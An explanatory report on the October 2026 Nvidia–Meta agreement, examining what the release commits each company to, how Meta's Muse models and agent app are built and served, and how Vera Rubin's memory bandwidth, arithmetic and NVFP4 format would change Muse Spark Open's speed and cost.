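# Running Meta's Muse AI models on Nvidia Vera Rubin chips under the October 2026 agreement

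## What Nvidia and Meta agreed in October 2026

On 26 October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced that they would work together to increase the speed and reduce the cost of Muse, Meta's family of AI models. According to the announcement (NVIDIA, 2026), Meta intends to install more of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's latest generation of data center hardware, and Nvidia will buy $3 billion of Meta shares. The announcement covers both the Muse models, which include Muse Spark, Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder, and a personal agent app, also called Muse, that runs on such models.

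A language model is a large mathematical function that reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that multiply the input as it passes through the model. Muse Glimmer, a small model that Meta has released for anyone to download, has 30 billion weights, according to NVIDIA's developer site. Models of its type use every weight to process each token, with roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, so Glimmer needs about 60 billion operations per token.

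A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out thousands of such operations at once. A central processing unit (CPU), a computer's general-purpose chip, does far fewer at a time but is better suited to varied work, such as opening files or choosing which program runs next. Nvidia quotes 20,000 tokens per second for Glimmer on a single GPU, which works out to about 1.2 quadrillion operations per second. Larger models run across many GPUs because their weights do not fit in one chip's memory and one chip could not serve enough users.

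Training is the process that sets the model's weights. The model predicts the next token in a passage, software measures the error, and a second calculation runs backwards through the model to find how each weight should change to reduce it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, which can take up thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model to respond to users, with the weights fixed. Because a company pays for a training run once but for inference on every request, a popular product can cost more to run than to build.

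An agent is an AI system that calls a model repeatedly to complete a task. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described agents in the announcement as software that "understands our goals, reasons, uses tools and gets work done". To book a trip, for example, an agent has to open a website, then read pages and choose links until it reaches the payment form, calling the model at least once at each step, whereas a chatbot would write a single answer. The Muse app, which Meta launched in September 2026, operates web pages, handles email and makes bookings. It keeps working after the user closes it and asks for confirmation before sending a message or paying, according to 孙 (2026), in *AMD砸67亿入股Meta！首批Helios系统已安装测试*, a Chinese-language report.

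Shortly before the announcement, on an earnings call on 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave the Muse app's computing needs as one reason why Meta had not yet launched it worldwide. He said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the app in about six weeks, and that about a quarter of them used it every day. 孙 reports that Meta expects to bring the computing cost of each unit of service below a tenth of its present level within a year by using capacity that is idle at quiet hours, switching to more efficient models and improving inference.

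### The promises, verb by verb

Nvidia and Meta have not published a contract for the joint work, so the press release is the main evidence of what each company has agreed to do. The release uses much firmer verbs for some parts of the work than for others.

The companies "will partner to expand their work on Muse", aiming to improve inference and training performance. This commits them to work together but not to achieve a particular result. The release does not define performance, which could mean the number of tokens a whole system produces each second, the wait before a user sees an answer, or the time a training run takes. There was earlier work to expand, since Nvidia had already optimized Muse Glimmer for its desktop and workstation hardware, although tuning a small model for one person's computer is a much smaller job than tuning a service for millions of people.

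The companies use a weaker verb, "intend", for their plan to optimize "across workflows" to maximize performance and improve total cost of ownership. Total cost of ownership is the full cost of a system over its life, including purchase, electricity, cooling, buildings and upkeep. For an AI service, the useful figure is that total divided by the number of tokens the system produces. If new software doubles a rack's token output without changing the cost of owning and running it, the cost per token halves. A more expensive machine can also lower the cost per token if its output rises faster than its price. The companies do not list the workflows. The release also has no equivalent to Meta's own tenfold target, which Meta may pursue partly through measures unrelated to Nvidia, such as using machines during hours when they would otherwise sit idle.

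On hardware, too, Meta only "intends to expand" its use of Nvidia equipment to run the next generation of agents. The additions are to include both Vera Rubin and Vera CPUs. The summary at the head of the release is worded more firmly, as "Meta to expand", but the body text is more careful and probably the better guide. *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that companies often deploy the two chips together, in a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. The separate mention of Vera CPUs suggests that Meta will also use some of them on their own.

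Nvidia says the purpose of this expansion is "maximum performance per watt". Performance per watt matters because electricity supply often limits what a data center can do. A one-gigawatt site can serve twice as many requests without more power if its machines produce twice as many tokens for the same energy. Meta is building four clusters of more than a gigawatt each. The release doesn't quantify "maximum" or compare the new machines with those Meta already has.

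The companies say Meta "will" deploy Spectrum-X Ethernet, Nvidia's equipment for connecting servers, and BlueField-4, a chip family that speeds up networking, storage and security tasks. This is the firmest statement about equipment in the release, which uses softer wording for Vera Rubin, the product that drew the headlines. Meta was already using Spectrum-X, so that part is not new.

The weakest promise concerns security. Meta and Nvidia "will also consider" working together on OpenShell, a toolkit that runs agents in isolated environments, and Sentry, a tool for monitoring what agents do. Meta could decline both without breaking any promise in the release. The summary also lists processing structured, unstructured and graph data as a possible collaboration, but this does not appear in the paragraphs describing the joint work.

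### Whether Muse "moves" to Vera Rubin

Muse models and agents already run on Nvidia infrastructure, and the two companies plan to optimize them further, according to *NVIDIA Bets $3 Billion On Meta* (Lilly, 2026). *Nvidia, Meta Deepen AI Ties With $3 Billion Investment Deal* (Reuters, 2026) likewise reports closer work on the performance and cost of models that already run on Nvidia equipment. Lilly's headline says Muse "moves" to Vera Rubin, which suggests that the models will leave one set of machines for another, but the article does not go that far.

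The release supports the articles rather than the headline. Expanding a deployment means adding to it, and nothing in the text indicates that Meta will retire the chips it now uses for Muse. The sentence about Vera Rubin mentions only "next-generation AI agents", not Muse. Still, some future Muse models will probably run on Vera Rubin, because Zuckerberg said in February that Meta would build Vera Rubin clusters to deliver "personal superintelligence", and in October he described Muse as the means of bringing personal superintelligence to everyone. These statements do not show which models will run on the new hardware, when, or what share of the work it will take.

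The $3 billion in the agreement goes from Nvidia to Meta in exchange for shares. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia’s new Vera Rubin chips are heading to Meta*, linked the chips to "a $3bn deal", which a reader could mistake for the price of an order. Neither company has put a price on the additional hardware.

Nvidia is not Meta's only supplier. Its rival AMD published its own statement about Meta on 27 October, one day after the Nvidia announcement. *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running* (Dina, 2026) reports that AMD's EPYC CPUs support the computing behind the Muse app, and that Meta has installed and is testing the first of AMD's Helios racks, which hold 72 GPUs each. Meta also uses AMD's Instinct GPUs in production, for training and for the systems that rank and recommend content. Zuckerberg credited AMD with helping to build "the compute that's running our frontier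 models".

The statement about EPYC chips bears directly on the Muse app, though CPUs handle only part of its computing. AMD also said that its chips supported Muse Spark Open on launch day, but that shows only that people can run the open model on AMD hardware, and Meta may serve its own users from other machines. Zuckerberg's remark is the broadest and does not name a Muse model, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Muse depends on Nvidia alone. Meta had also signed a separate agreement with AMD in February for several generations of GPUs, CPUs and racks. Meta (2026) expected shipments for the first GPU deployment to begin in the second half of the year, and the plan allows for up to six gigawatts of AMD-based capacity.

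### What the release leaves out

Several facts that an engineer or an investor would want are missing from the October text:

- the number of GPUs, CPUs or racks that Meta will add, and the sites that will receive them;
- the date on which any Muse model will start to train or run on Vera Rubin;
- a target for speed, energy use or cost, and a baseline against which to measure it;
- the Muse models that the joint work covers, and how the effort divides between training and inference;
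- any undertaking by Meta to use Nvidia hardware exclusively, or by Nvidia to reserve supply for Meta.

The missing baseline may be the most serious gap. If Meta reports next year that a Muse model costs half as much to serve, readers won't be able to tell from the October release whether the saving came from the new chips, better software on the old chips, a smaller model or fuller use of machines at night. The release's statements about the present are just as hard to check. Nvidia wrote that Muse had shown "frontier-level benchmark performance" and surging downloads, but TechSpot pointed out in *Meta gets $3 billion from Nvidia* (2026) that the release gives no figures for either.

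### What October added to February

The two companies had already announced a multi-year infrastructure partnership in February 2026, and much of the October text restates it. Axios reported in *Meta to buy millions more chips from Nvidia* (2026) that Meta would buy millions of chips for its US data centers, including standalone Grace CPUs (the generation before Vera), Blackwell GPUs (the generation before Rubin) and the upcoming Vera Rubin systems. The partnership also covered Vera CPUs. The companies did not disclose the financial terms. Meta said in its February statement that it had adopted Spectrum-X across its infrastructure and that engineers from both companies would optimize AI models for Meta's core workloads.

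| Subject | February 2026 | October 2026 | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin | Meta will build clusters on the platform | Meta intends to expand deployment | An intention to add more, without a quantity |
| CPUs | Standalone Grace CPUs, and Vera CPUs | More Vera CPUs | A stated purpose: running agents |
| Networking | Meta has adopted Spectrum-X across its infrastructure | Meta will deploy Spectrum-X and BlueField-4 | BlueField-4 |
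| Joint engineering | Optimize AI models across Meta's core workloads | Optimize the Muse models and the Muse agent | Muse by name, and total cost of ownership as an aim |
| Security | Nvidia Confidential Computing for private messaging on WhatsApp | The companies will consider OpenShell and Sentry | Tools made for agents, under consideration only |
| Money | Purchase terms undisclosed | Nvidia will invest $3 billion in Meta | The share purchase |

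The October agreement added few quantifiable hardware commitments, and Meta had decided to buy Vera Rubin at least eight months earlier. The joint engineering changed more. In February, the engineers' commitment covered Meta's "core workloads", which include the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements, so they could have met it by working on those systems alone. In October, the companies named Muse and made lowering its running cost an explicit aim. This commitment is narrower but more useful, because Muse's computing needs were holding back Meta's worldwide launch.

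The share purchase is a separate transaction, part of a large stock offering to raise money for Meta's AI infrastructure. According to EconoTimes in *Meta Discloses About $35 Billion in Offerings* (2026), Meta's filing listed only nonbinding interest of up to $5 billion from Nvidia, AMD and the chipmaker Broadcom combined. Meta (2026) announced the offering's pricing on 26 October, but pricing sets the terms of a sale without completing it. No notice that Nvidia's purchase had closed had been found by early December 2026.

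AMD's statement of 27 October also contains more engineering detail about what is running at Meta than Nvidia's does, including the racks under test. No later account of the joint work on Muse, and no measurement of a Muse model on Vera Rubin, has surfaced from Nvidia or Meta.

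## The Muse models and the machines they run on today

The cost of running Muse today depends on which model an agent calls and which machine runs it. Meta has published the size and design of one large Muse model, Muse Spark Open, and described the site where it trained the Muse family. It has published much less about the machines that serve the Muse app.

### The family since April 2026

Meta released the first Muse Spark, its first new AI model in a year, in April 2026. *Life After Llama* rates it as strong on some health and image tests but weaker at coding and agent work. Meta kept the model's weights private, whereas anyone could download the weights of its previous model family, Llama.

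Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July with its first paid API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. *Meta Sparks A Price War* lists the charges as $1.25 per million tokens of input and $4.25 per million tokens of output. Cached input, which the system has recently processed and kept, costs $0.15 per million tokens. These prices are for version 1.1, and Meta may charge differently for later models. Version 1.2 followed in August and version 1.3 on 2 September. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that 1.3 would help prepare the way for personal agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). At first, only developers in the United States could use the API, through a waitlist, but Meta now offers version 1.3 more widely as a public preview.

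The Muse app came out on 8 September, with Muse Spark as its model. Users send it tasks as messages, in the app itself or in WhatsApp. Each user gets a virtual machine (a private computer simulated in Meta's cloud) with its own browser and storage, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). A separate agent called Sentinel runs on the same machine and has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. The app is free for ordinary use, with subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Wang said the subscriptions help cover the computing costs of "real power users".

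Muse Wonder followed on 12 October, for longer and harder tasks at work and at home. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), developers can use it through the API and Muse Code, Meta's coding tool. A companion model, Muse Wonder Full, is available only to Muse Code subscribers. Meta trained the models to retrieve relevant details from earlier conversations and to try other approaches when they get stuck on a task. It plans to bring Muse Wonder to the Muse app soon, starting with paying users.

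On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open, a model for coding and agent work whose weights anyone can download. The license lets many developers use it for free, with some commercial limits, and several cloud companies run it for customers who lack the hardware, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 with extra safety training, and it has the same base model as version 1.3, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta engineers. A base model is the network after the first and longest stage of training, before developers tune it for particular uses. Tuning rarely changes the number of weights, so the published design of Muse Spark Open is very likely also the design of Muse Spark 1.3, the newest Muse Spark when the app launched.

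### How Muse Spark Open works

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights but uses only about 42 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks.

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, then a large block of weights transforms the result. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes the small Muse Glimmer as a dense model, meaning every token goes through the whole block. A mixture of experts instead has many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router, a small calculation that chooses among them.

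Muse Spark Open has 256 experts and uses eight for each token, according to NVIDIA's *Scale Agentic Coding Workflows with Meta’s Muse Spark Open* (2026). In a typical design, the router scores every expert, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs in proportion to those scores. The next token may go to a different eight. Any specialization develops as training adjusts the router and the experts together, because engineers do not assign subjects to the experts.

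Each token uses 8 of the 256 experts, or about 3%, but 42 billion of the 816 billion weights, or about 5%, because it also uses some shared weights, such as those for attention. If all the experts are the same size, there are about 17 billion shared weights and 799 billion in the experts, of which a token uses about 25 billion.

At two operations per weight, this design lets Muse Spark Open process each token with about 84 billion operations, while a dense model of the same size would need about 1.6 trillion. Muse Spark Open has 27 times as many weights as Muse Glimmer but does only 40% more arithmetic per token.

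It doesn't save memory in the same way. The router may send the next token to any expert, so the machine has to keep all 816 billion weights ready. *What Muse Spark Open's 816B size means for developers* (Owen, 2026) puts the model at about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. Meta also supplies the weights in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, which takes roughly a quarter of the space.

Meta showed the difference between memory and arithmetic by running Muse Spark Open on two Apple Mac Studios with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Together they hold about a terabyte, too little for the 16-bit version, so the demonstration must have used a more compact one. Each Mac can read weights from memory at 1.2 terabytes per second, which Meta describes as fast enough for the small part of the model that each token needs. A dense model with 816 billion weights would fit in the same two machines but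 run about 19 times slower, because the machines would have to read every weight for every token.

The model can work with up to 1 million tokens at once, a limit known as its context window. Nvidia says this is enough for an entire software project with thousands of files. A perception encoder with 1.8 billion weights converts images, video frames and sound into the same kind of internal numbers the model uses for text. A coding agent can therefore examine an error log and a screenshot of the fault in a single request.

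Meta has described the size of Muse Wonder only by comparison, saying that it and Muse Wonder Full "build on larger, stronger base models" than Muse Spark. The comparison doesn't show how much more memory and arithmetic they need. If Meta added experts but kept the number that each token uses the same, Muse Wonder needs more memory but little extra arithmetic. If each token passes through more weights, the model needs more of both.

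Meta has some evidence that the larger size helps a personal agent. It tested Muse Wonder Full and Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had targeted in the later stages of training and on tasks it had not, and varied how much each model reasoned. Both models did better on the untargeted tasks when they reasoned for longer. But Muse Wonder Full scored higher on those tasks than its targeted-task score would predict, judging by how Muse Spark 1.3's two scores were related. Meta credits the larger base model, although the models may also differ in other ways. People ask personal agents for many things that developers did not train for, so Meta has a reason to move the app to a larger model even if each token costs more.

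### Why a personal agent is costly to serve

An agent's repeated calls to the model quickly add up to a large number of input tokens, because each call has to include the history of the task so far. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and personal details, takes 50 steps, and adds 2,000 tokens of web pages and other results after each one. By the last step, the history is 108,000 tokens long, but the model has received 2.95 million tokens of input in total.

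At the July API prices, that input would cost $3.69 if the model reprocessed all of it at every step, or about $0.56 if the system kept its earlier results and processed only what was new. But kept results take up memory, and an agent may wait a long time for a reply or the user's approval.

Muse also works between user requests. 龙, in *扎克伯格谈Muse*, a Chinese-language report on an interview with Zuckerberg, describes a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent at intervals to check the user's goals and move tasks forward. The agent also writes code in the background to complete everyday jobs. At night it reviews what has happened and adds to its memory, according to Huxiu's *扎克伯格谈Muse* (2026), which covers another interview. These memories add to the model's later input. For Muse to remember a friend's dietary restrictions before it sends a dinner invitation, for example, the system has to find them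 and give them to the model again.

When Muse makes a tool call, such as opening a website or running a program, the work takes place on the user's virtual machine, which needs CPU time, memory and storage. Meta has to provide these for every active user in addition to the GPUs that run the model.

Huxiu reports that the free allowance is 100 million tokens a week plus the virtual machine. At the July API prices, a week's tokens would cost $15 if they were all cached input, $125 if all new input and $425 if all output. Even the lowest figure comes to about $65 a month, more than three times the price of the cheaper subscription. However, Meta's own costs are probably lower than its prices, and few people are likely to use the full allowance.

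The number of users multiplies all of this. Meta says 10 million people have set up the app and a quarter of them are active on any given day, which implies about 2.5 million daily users. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports a figure similar to Meta's 10 million from the research firm Sensor Tower, which estimated 10.2 million US downloads within 40 days of launch. Sensor Tower also estimated that 30% of new users were using the app a week later, and that Muse took up 39% of Meta's advertising spending in the first weeks of October. The app may therefore grow more slowly once Meta advertises it less.

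Shopping is the most common use, according to Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). More than a quarter of Muse users shop with it, and their average purchase is over $200. Shopping probably takes more computing than most requests, because the agent may have to open and compare many pages before buying. Shopping may also help pay for the service, since Meta plans to keep the app free for most people and take a share of sales made through it.

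Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta was building enough capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, in Ukrainian). That is about 100 times the number who have set up the app so far. If a billion people each used it as much as current users do, and Meta achieved the tenfold cut in unit cost that it expects, its total computing bill would still be ten times today's.

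### Prometheus and its racks

Meta trained the Muse models at Prometheus, a group of data centers in New Albany, Ohio. Two years ago the site handled ordinary web traffic. It now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to *Inside Prometheus*, an account by Meta's engineers (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026). The GPUs are in older data centers, newer ones designed for AI, and structures that Meta can put up quickly. Fiber-optic cables connect the buildings so the whole site can work as one machine. Meta has finished the first phase, which it used to train Muse Wonder and other models, and plans to reach about 1 million GPUs.

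Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), published in February, gave the completed cluster's capacity as 1 gigawatt. A million GPUs would probably need more. Lockwood (2026) notes in *Meta's GB200 cluster* that Meta has disclosed a 150-megawatt cluster of 83,000 GPUs, spread over five buildings. This works out to about 1.8 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the other equipment. At the same rate, a million GPUs would need about 1.8 gigawatts.

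Prometheus had two kinds of Nvidia system in October, and Lee and colleagues wrote that a third, based on Vera Rubin NVL72, was "arriving soon". The oldest is Catalina, Meta's version of the GB200 NVL72. Nvidia's standard version puts 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack. Meta splits them across two racks of 36 and connects them with NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs, so all 72 still work as a single accelerator.

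A fast link is especially useful for a mixture of experts. Muse Spark Open is too big for the memory of one Blackwell GPU, even in the 4-bit format, so engineers have to spread the experts over several. At each layer that has experts, the system has to send each token's data to the GPUs that hold its eight experts and collect the results. On a slow link, the GPUs would spend much of their time waiting for data.

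Catalina also has more CPUs than the standard system, with one Grace CPU for every GPU instead of one for every two. Lockwood counts 18 trays in each of the two racks, with two GPUs and two CPUs per tray. Liquid carries heat from the chips to four more racks alongside, which release it into the air. One 72-GPU system therefore takes up six racks, which Lockwood criticizes as the result of forcing supercomputer hardware into buildings not designed for it.

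The newer system at Prometheus appears to be the GB300 NVL72, which uses Blackwell Ultra, an improved version of the Blackwell GPU. NVIDIA says Meta trained Muse Spark Open on GB300 racks, and Lee and colleagues say Meta used the first phase of Prometheus to train the Muse models.

Both accounts are about training. It is less clear which machines serve the Muse app, because neither Nvidia nor AMD has published a breakdown of the equipment behind it. The most relevant public figures for serving are Nvidia's own figures for Muse Spark Open on GB300 racks.

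### Reading Nvidia's GB300 figures

Nvidia says that a GB300 NVL72 running Muse Spark Open can produce up to 50,000 tokens per second for each GPU and up to 600 tokens per second for each user. The first figure is throughput, the output of the whole system, divided by the number of GPUs, and the second is interactivity, the speed that one user sees. A system cannot reach both maximums at once, because the settings that raise one lower the other, so the figures do not mean that each GPU can serve 83 people at 600 tokens per second.

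The conflict comes from how GPUs generate text. To produce a token, a GPU must fetch the weights it needs from memory, and for a single request, this takes much longer than the arithmetic. Operators therefore process many requests in a batch so the GPU can fetch a weight once and use it for all of them. This raises total output, but each step takes longer, and every user in the batch has to wait for it to finish.

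A mixture of experts makes the wait longer, because different requests use different experts. The table gives a rough calculation for Muse Spark Open, assuming that the router chooses all experts equally often and that a step takes as long as the GPUs take to fetch the weights.

| Requests in the batch | Weights fetched per step | Speed for each user | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 billion | 100% | 1× |
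| 10 | 234 billion | 18% | 1.8× |
| 100 | 783 billion | 5% | 5.4× |
| 1,000 | 816 billion | 5% | 51× |

With 100 requests, the GPUs already fetch nearly all the weights at every step, so each user's speed drops to about a twentieth of what a single user would get. Going from 100 requests to 1,000 slows each user only slightly more and raises total output almost tenfold. Real systems do worse than this with large batches, because the arithmetic and the stored history of each conversation also begin to take up time. The 72 GPUs in a rack share the fetching, which raises the speeds in every row, but the operator still has to choose between serving a few users quickly and serving many more slowly.

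The same applies to much smaller machines. LMSYS reports that Muse Glimmer generates up to 1,452 tokens per second in total on a single Nvidia gaming card, and up to 236 for one user.

The Muse app has uses for both settings. A person talking to the agent notices delays, so those requests need small batches and cost more per token. Nobody is waiting for the nightly memory review or most of the heartbeat checks, so Meta could run them in very large batches, which would be too slow for a conversation but cost much less.

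## What changes when a model moves from Blackwell to Vera Rubin

A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has the same number of GPUs as a GB200 or GB300 system at Prometheus. The new GPUs do arithmetic, read their memory and exchange data faster, but the speedups differ. How much a model gains depends on which of these operations limited its speed on Blackwell.

### The parts that set a model's speed

The table gives the main figures for one GPU in each system. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second.

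| Per GPU | GB200 | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 arithmetic | 10 petaflops | 15 petaflops | 35 petaflops, or 50 with sparsity |
| Memory capacity | 192 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| NVLink bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s |

The Rubin column uses Nvidia's current specification page, which lists lower bandwidths than the company gave earlier. At the January 2026 launch, Nvidia gave the memory bandwidth as 22 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. Nvidia repeated that figure in a July description of the chip's design and gave 3.6 TB/s for NVLink. The current figures are 13% and 17% lower, respectively. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* linked an earlier cut in memory bandwidth, to about 20 TB/s, with the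 limits of Nvidia's memory suppliers. An Nvidia datasheet still lists a rack's total NVLink bandwidth as 260 TB/s, while the current page lists 216 TB/s.

Most of a language model's arithmetic happens in the Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply matrices (grids of numbers). To produce one number of the result, a Tensor Core multiplies each entry in a row by the matching entry in a column and adds up the products. Blackwell processes 64 pairs of 4-bit numbers in each step, while Rubin processes 128 in the same number of clock cycles, so a calculation that took four steps takes two.

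According to Together AI's *To Infinity and Beyond* (2026), Rubin also has 224 of the units that contain these cores, compared with 148 on the B200, the Blackwell GPU for ordinary servers. The longer step and the extra units would together triple the speed. The rated speed rises nearly fourfold, from 9 petaflops to 35, so the rest of the increase probably comes from a faster clock.

The figure of 50 petaflops is harder to reach because Nvidia marks it as a sparse specification, meaning the chip skips some multiplications where one of the numbers is zero. Nvidia uses this figure to claim five times the arithmetic speed of GB200. Without sparsity, the gain is 3.5 times over GB200 and only about 2.3 times over GB300, which already reaches about 15 petaflops according to *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300*, a post from vLLM, an open-source project that makes software for serving models.

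During attention, the model scores how relevant each earlier token is. Rubin can create the zeros it needs by keeping two of every four scores and setting the others to zero. Nvidia describes this as safe and effective, but *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) notes that the company has published no accuracy data and that dropping half the scores may reduce accuracy. It adds that an earlier Nvidia feature for skipping zeros in the weights went unused because developers would have had to prune and retrain their models. The 35-petaflop figure is therefore the safer basis for estimates about Muse.

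A GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Rubin uses HBM4, whose connection to the processor is twice as wide as Blackwell's, so more data can cross at once. Rubin's memory bandwidth is 2.4 times the 8 TB/s that CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out both generations, lists for GB200. Rubin has the same memory capacity as GB300, 288 GB per GPU. GB300 had raised it from 192 GB, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*.

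GB200's NVLink bandwidth is 1.8 TB/s, counting traffic in both directions, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*. Rubin's is 3 TB/s, 1.7 times as much. A mixture-of-experts model often sends small messages over these links, so the fixed delay of each transfer can matter as much as the bandwidth. Blackwell GPUs exchange extra messages to confirm that data has arrived, whereas a receiving Rubin GPU can count the incoming writes and start work when the count is complete.

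The faster chip also draws much more power. Together AI lists a peak of 2,300 watts for a Rubin GPU and 1,000 for a B200. At those peaks, Rubin does about 1.7 times as much dense arithmetic per watt, but its memory bandwidth per watt is almost the same. Any large gain in performance per watt under the October agreement would therefore have to come mostly from keeping the chips busier with useful work.

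### How NVFP4 stores a weight

Developers commonly store a model's weights as 16-bit numbers. Shorter numbers use less memory, and the GPU can read more of them each second, but a 4-bit number has only 16 codes. In the 4-bit format NVFP4, one bit gives the sign, two give the exponent and one gives the fraction. The available values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Most weights are small fractions that would round to zero, so NVFP4 also stores scale factors that multiply these values to match the range of the weights.

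To compress a matrix, software divides it into blocks of 16 weights and chooses a scale for each block, typically one that maps the largest weight to 6. It then divides each weight by its block's scale, rounds the result to the nearest available value and stores the code for that value. Each block's scale takes another 8 bits. A single 32-bit scale for the whole matrix keeps the block scales within the range that 8 bits can express (NVIDIA, 2026). The Tensor Cores apply the scales as they multiply, so the GPU doesn't have to expand the weights first.

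Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.30, which gives a scale of 0.05. The table shows what happens to four of the weights, ignoring the small rounding of the scale. The last column shows the result if the same block also contained a weight of 3.0.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.05 | Stored value | Recovered weight | Recovered weight with a 3.0 in the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
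| 0.16 | 3.2 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.12 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| −0.02 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.025 | 0 |

One large weight raises the scale to 0.5, which removes most of the detail from the other weights that share that scale. In a block of 16, this can affect only 15 other weights, but with one scale for a whole matrix it could affect millions.

Sixteen 4-bit codes and one 8-bit scale take 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. The scale for the whole matrix adds almost nothing, because so many weights share it. A 16-bit model is therefore about 3.6 times the size of its NVFP4 version, close to Nvidia's figure of 3.5.

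Rubin reads the same NVFP4 weights as Blackwell and also has a more compact mode. Ibarra and colleagues describe it as storing each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values shared by 512 weights, which comes to 3.125 bits per weight including the table. Engineers can place the eight values wherever the weights cluster, which may preserve more accuracy per bit than evenly scaled rounding. But one table for 512 weights can't adapt as closely as NVFP4's scale for every 16, so the result depends on how well engineers fit the tables. The mode also multiplies in an 8-bit format at half the NVFP4 rate, so it suits work limited more by memory than by arithmetic.

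### What the memory allows for Muse Spark Open

At 4.5 bits each, the 816 billion weights of Muse Spark Open take up 459 GB. They need at least three GB200 GPUs but fit in two GB300 or two Rubin GPUs, with 117 GB to spare. Moving from GB300 to Rubin therefore gives the model no extra memory. In the 3-bit format, the weights would shrink to about 319 GB, still too much for one GPU.

The 42 billion weights that each token uses take up about 24 GB (23.6 GB before rounding). When a model writes an answer, the stage known as decode, the GPUs have to read these weights again for every new token. Dividing the memory bandwidth by that amount gives a ceiling on speed for one user. For the bandwidth of a single Rubin GPU:

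19,200 GB per second ÷ 23.6 GB per token ≈ 810 tokens per second

The same calculation for a Blackwell GPU gives about 340. When engineers split each layer's weights across several GPUs, the GPUs read their shares at the same time, so their bandwidths add up.

| GPUs sharing the reads | Blackwell, 8 TB/s each | Rubin, 19.2 TB/s each | Rubin at January's 22 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bandwidth only) | 340 | 810 | 930 |
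| 2 | 680 | 1,630 | 1,860 |
| 4 | 1,350 | 3,250 | 3,720 |
| 8 | 2,710 | 6,500 | 7,450 |

These ceilings, in tokens per second, assume that every weight is in NVFP4, the system handles one request at a time, and it reads nothing from the KV cache, the stored results for text it has already processed. They also assume that the GPUs reach their full rated bandwidth and lose no time exchanging data. Real speeds fall further below the ceiling as GPUs are added, because each GPU has less to read but the exchanges still take time.

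Nvidia's figure for Muse Spark Open on GB300, up to 600 tokens per second for one user, provides a rough check. Under the same assumptions, that speed requires 14.2 TB/s, which is 89% of the bandwidth of two GPUs or 22% of the bandwidth of eight. Few systems reach 89% of their bandwidth, so Nvidia probably used more than two GPUs for each request. It may also have used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. This can produce more than one token each time the weights are read, so the speed can exceed the ceiling.

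The assumption about NVFP4 makes a large difference. Developers often keep the most sensitive parts of a model in a higher-precision format. Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B NVFP4* describes a compressed version of the small Muse model in which the image-processing part and the first and last layers keep their original precision. When engineers from Meta and Nvidia tuned DeepSeek's models for GB200, they used 8-bit arithmetic for some attention calculations to protect quality, according to vLLM (2026).

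If Meta kept the roughly 17 billion shared weights of Muse Spark Open at 8 bits, the model would grow by less than 2%, from 459 GB to 466 GB. But the data read for each token would rise from 24 GB to 31 GB, which would lower the speed limit set by one Rubin GPU's bandwidth from 810 tokens per second to about 620. At 16 bits, the limit would be about 400. Blackwell's limits would fall in proportion, so Rubin's would still be 2.4 times as high.

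Faster arithmetic barely helps a single user. At 35 petaflops, a Rubin GPU would need about 2.4 microseconds to do the 84 billion operations behind one token, but about 1,200 microseconds to read the weights, so its Tensor Cores would be idle more than 99% of the time. Under these assumptions, the new chip is 2.4 times faster for that user, however much its arithmetic has improved.

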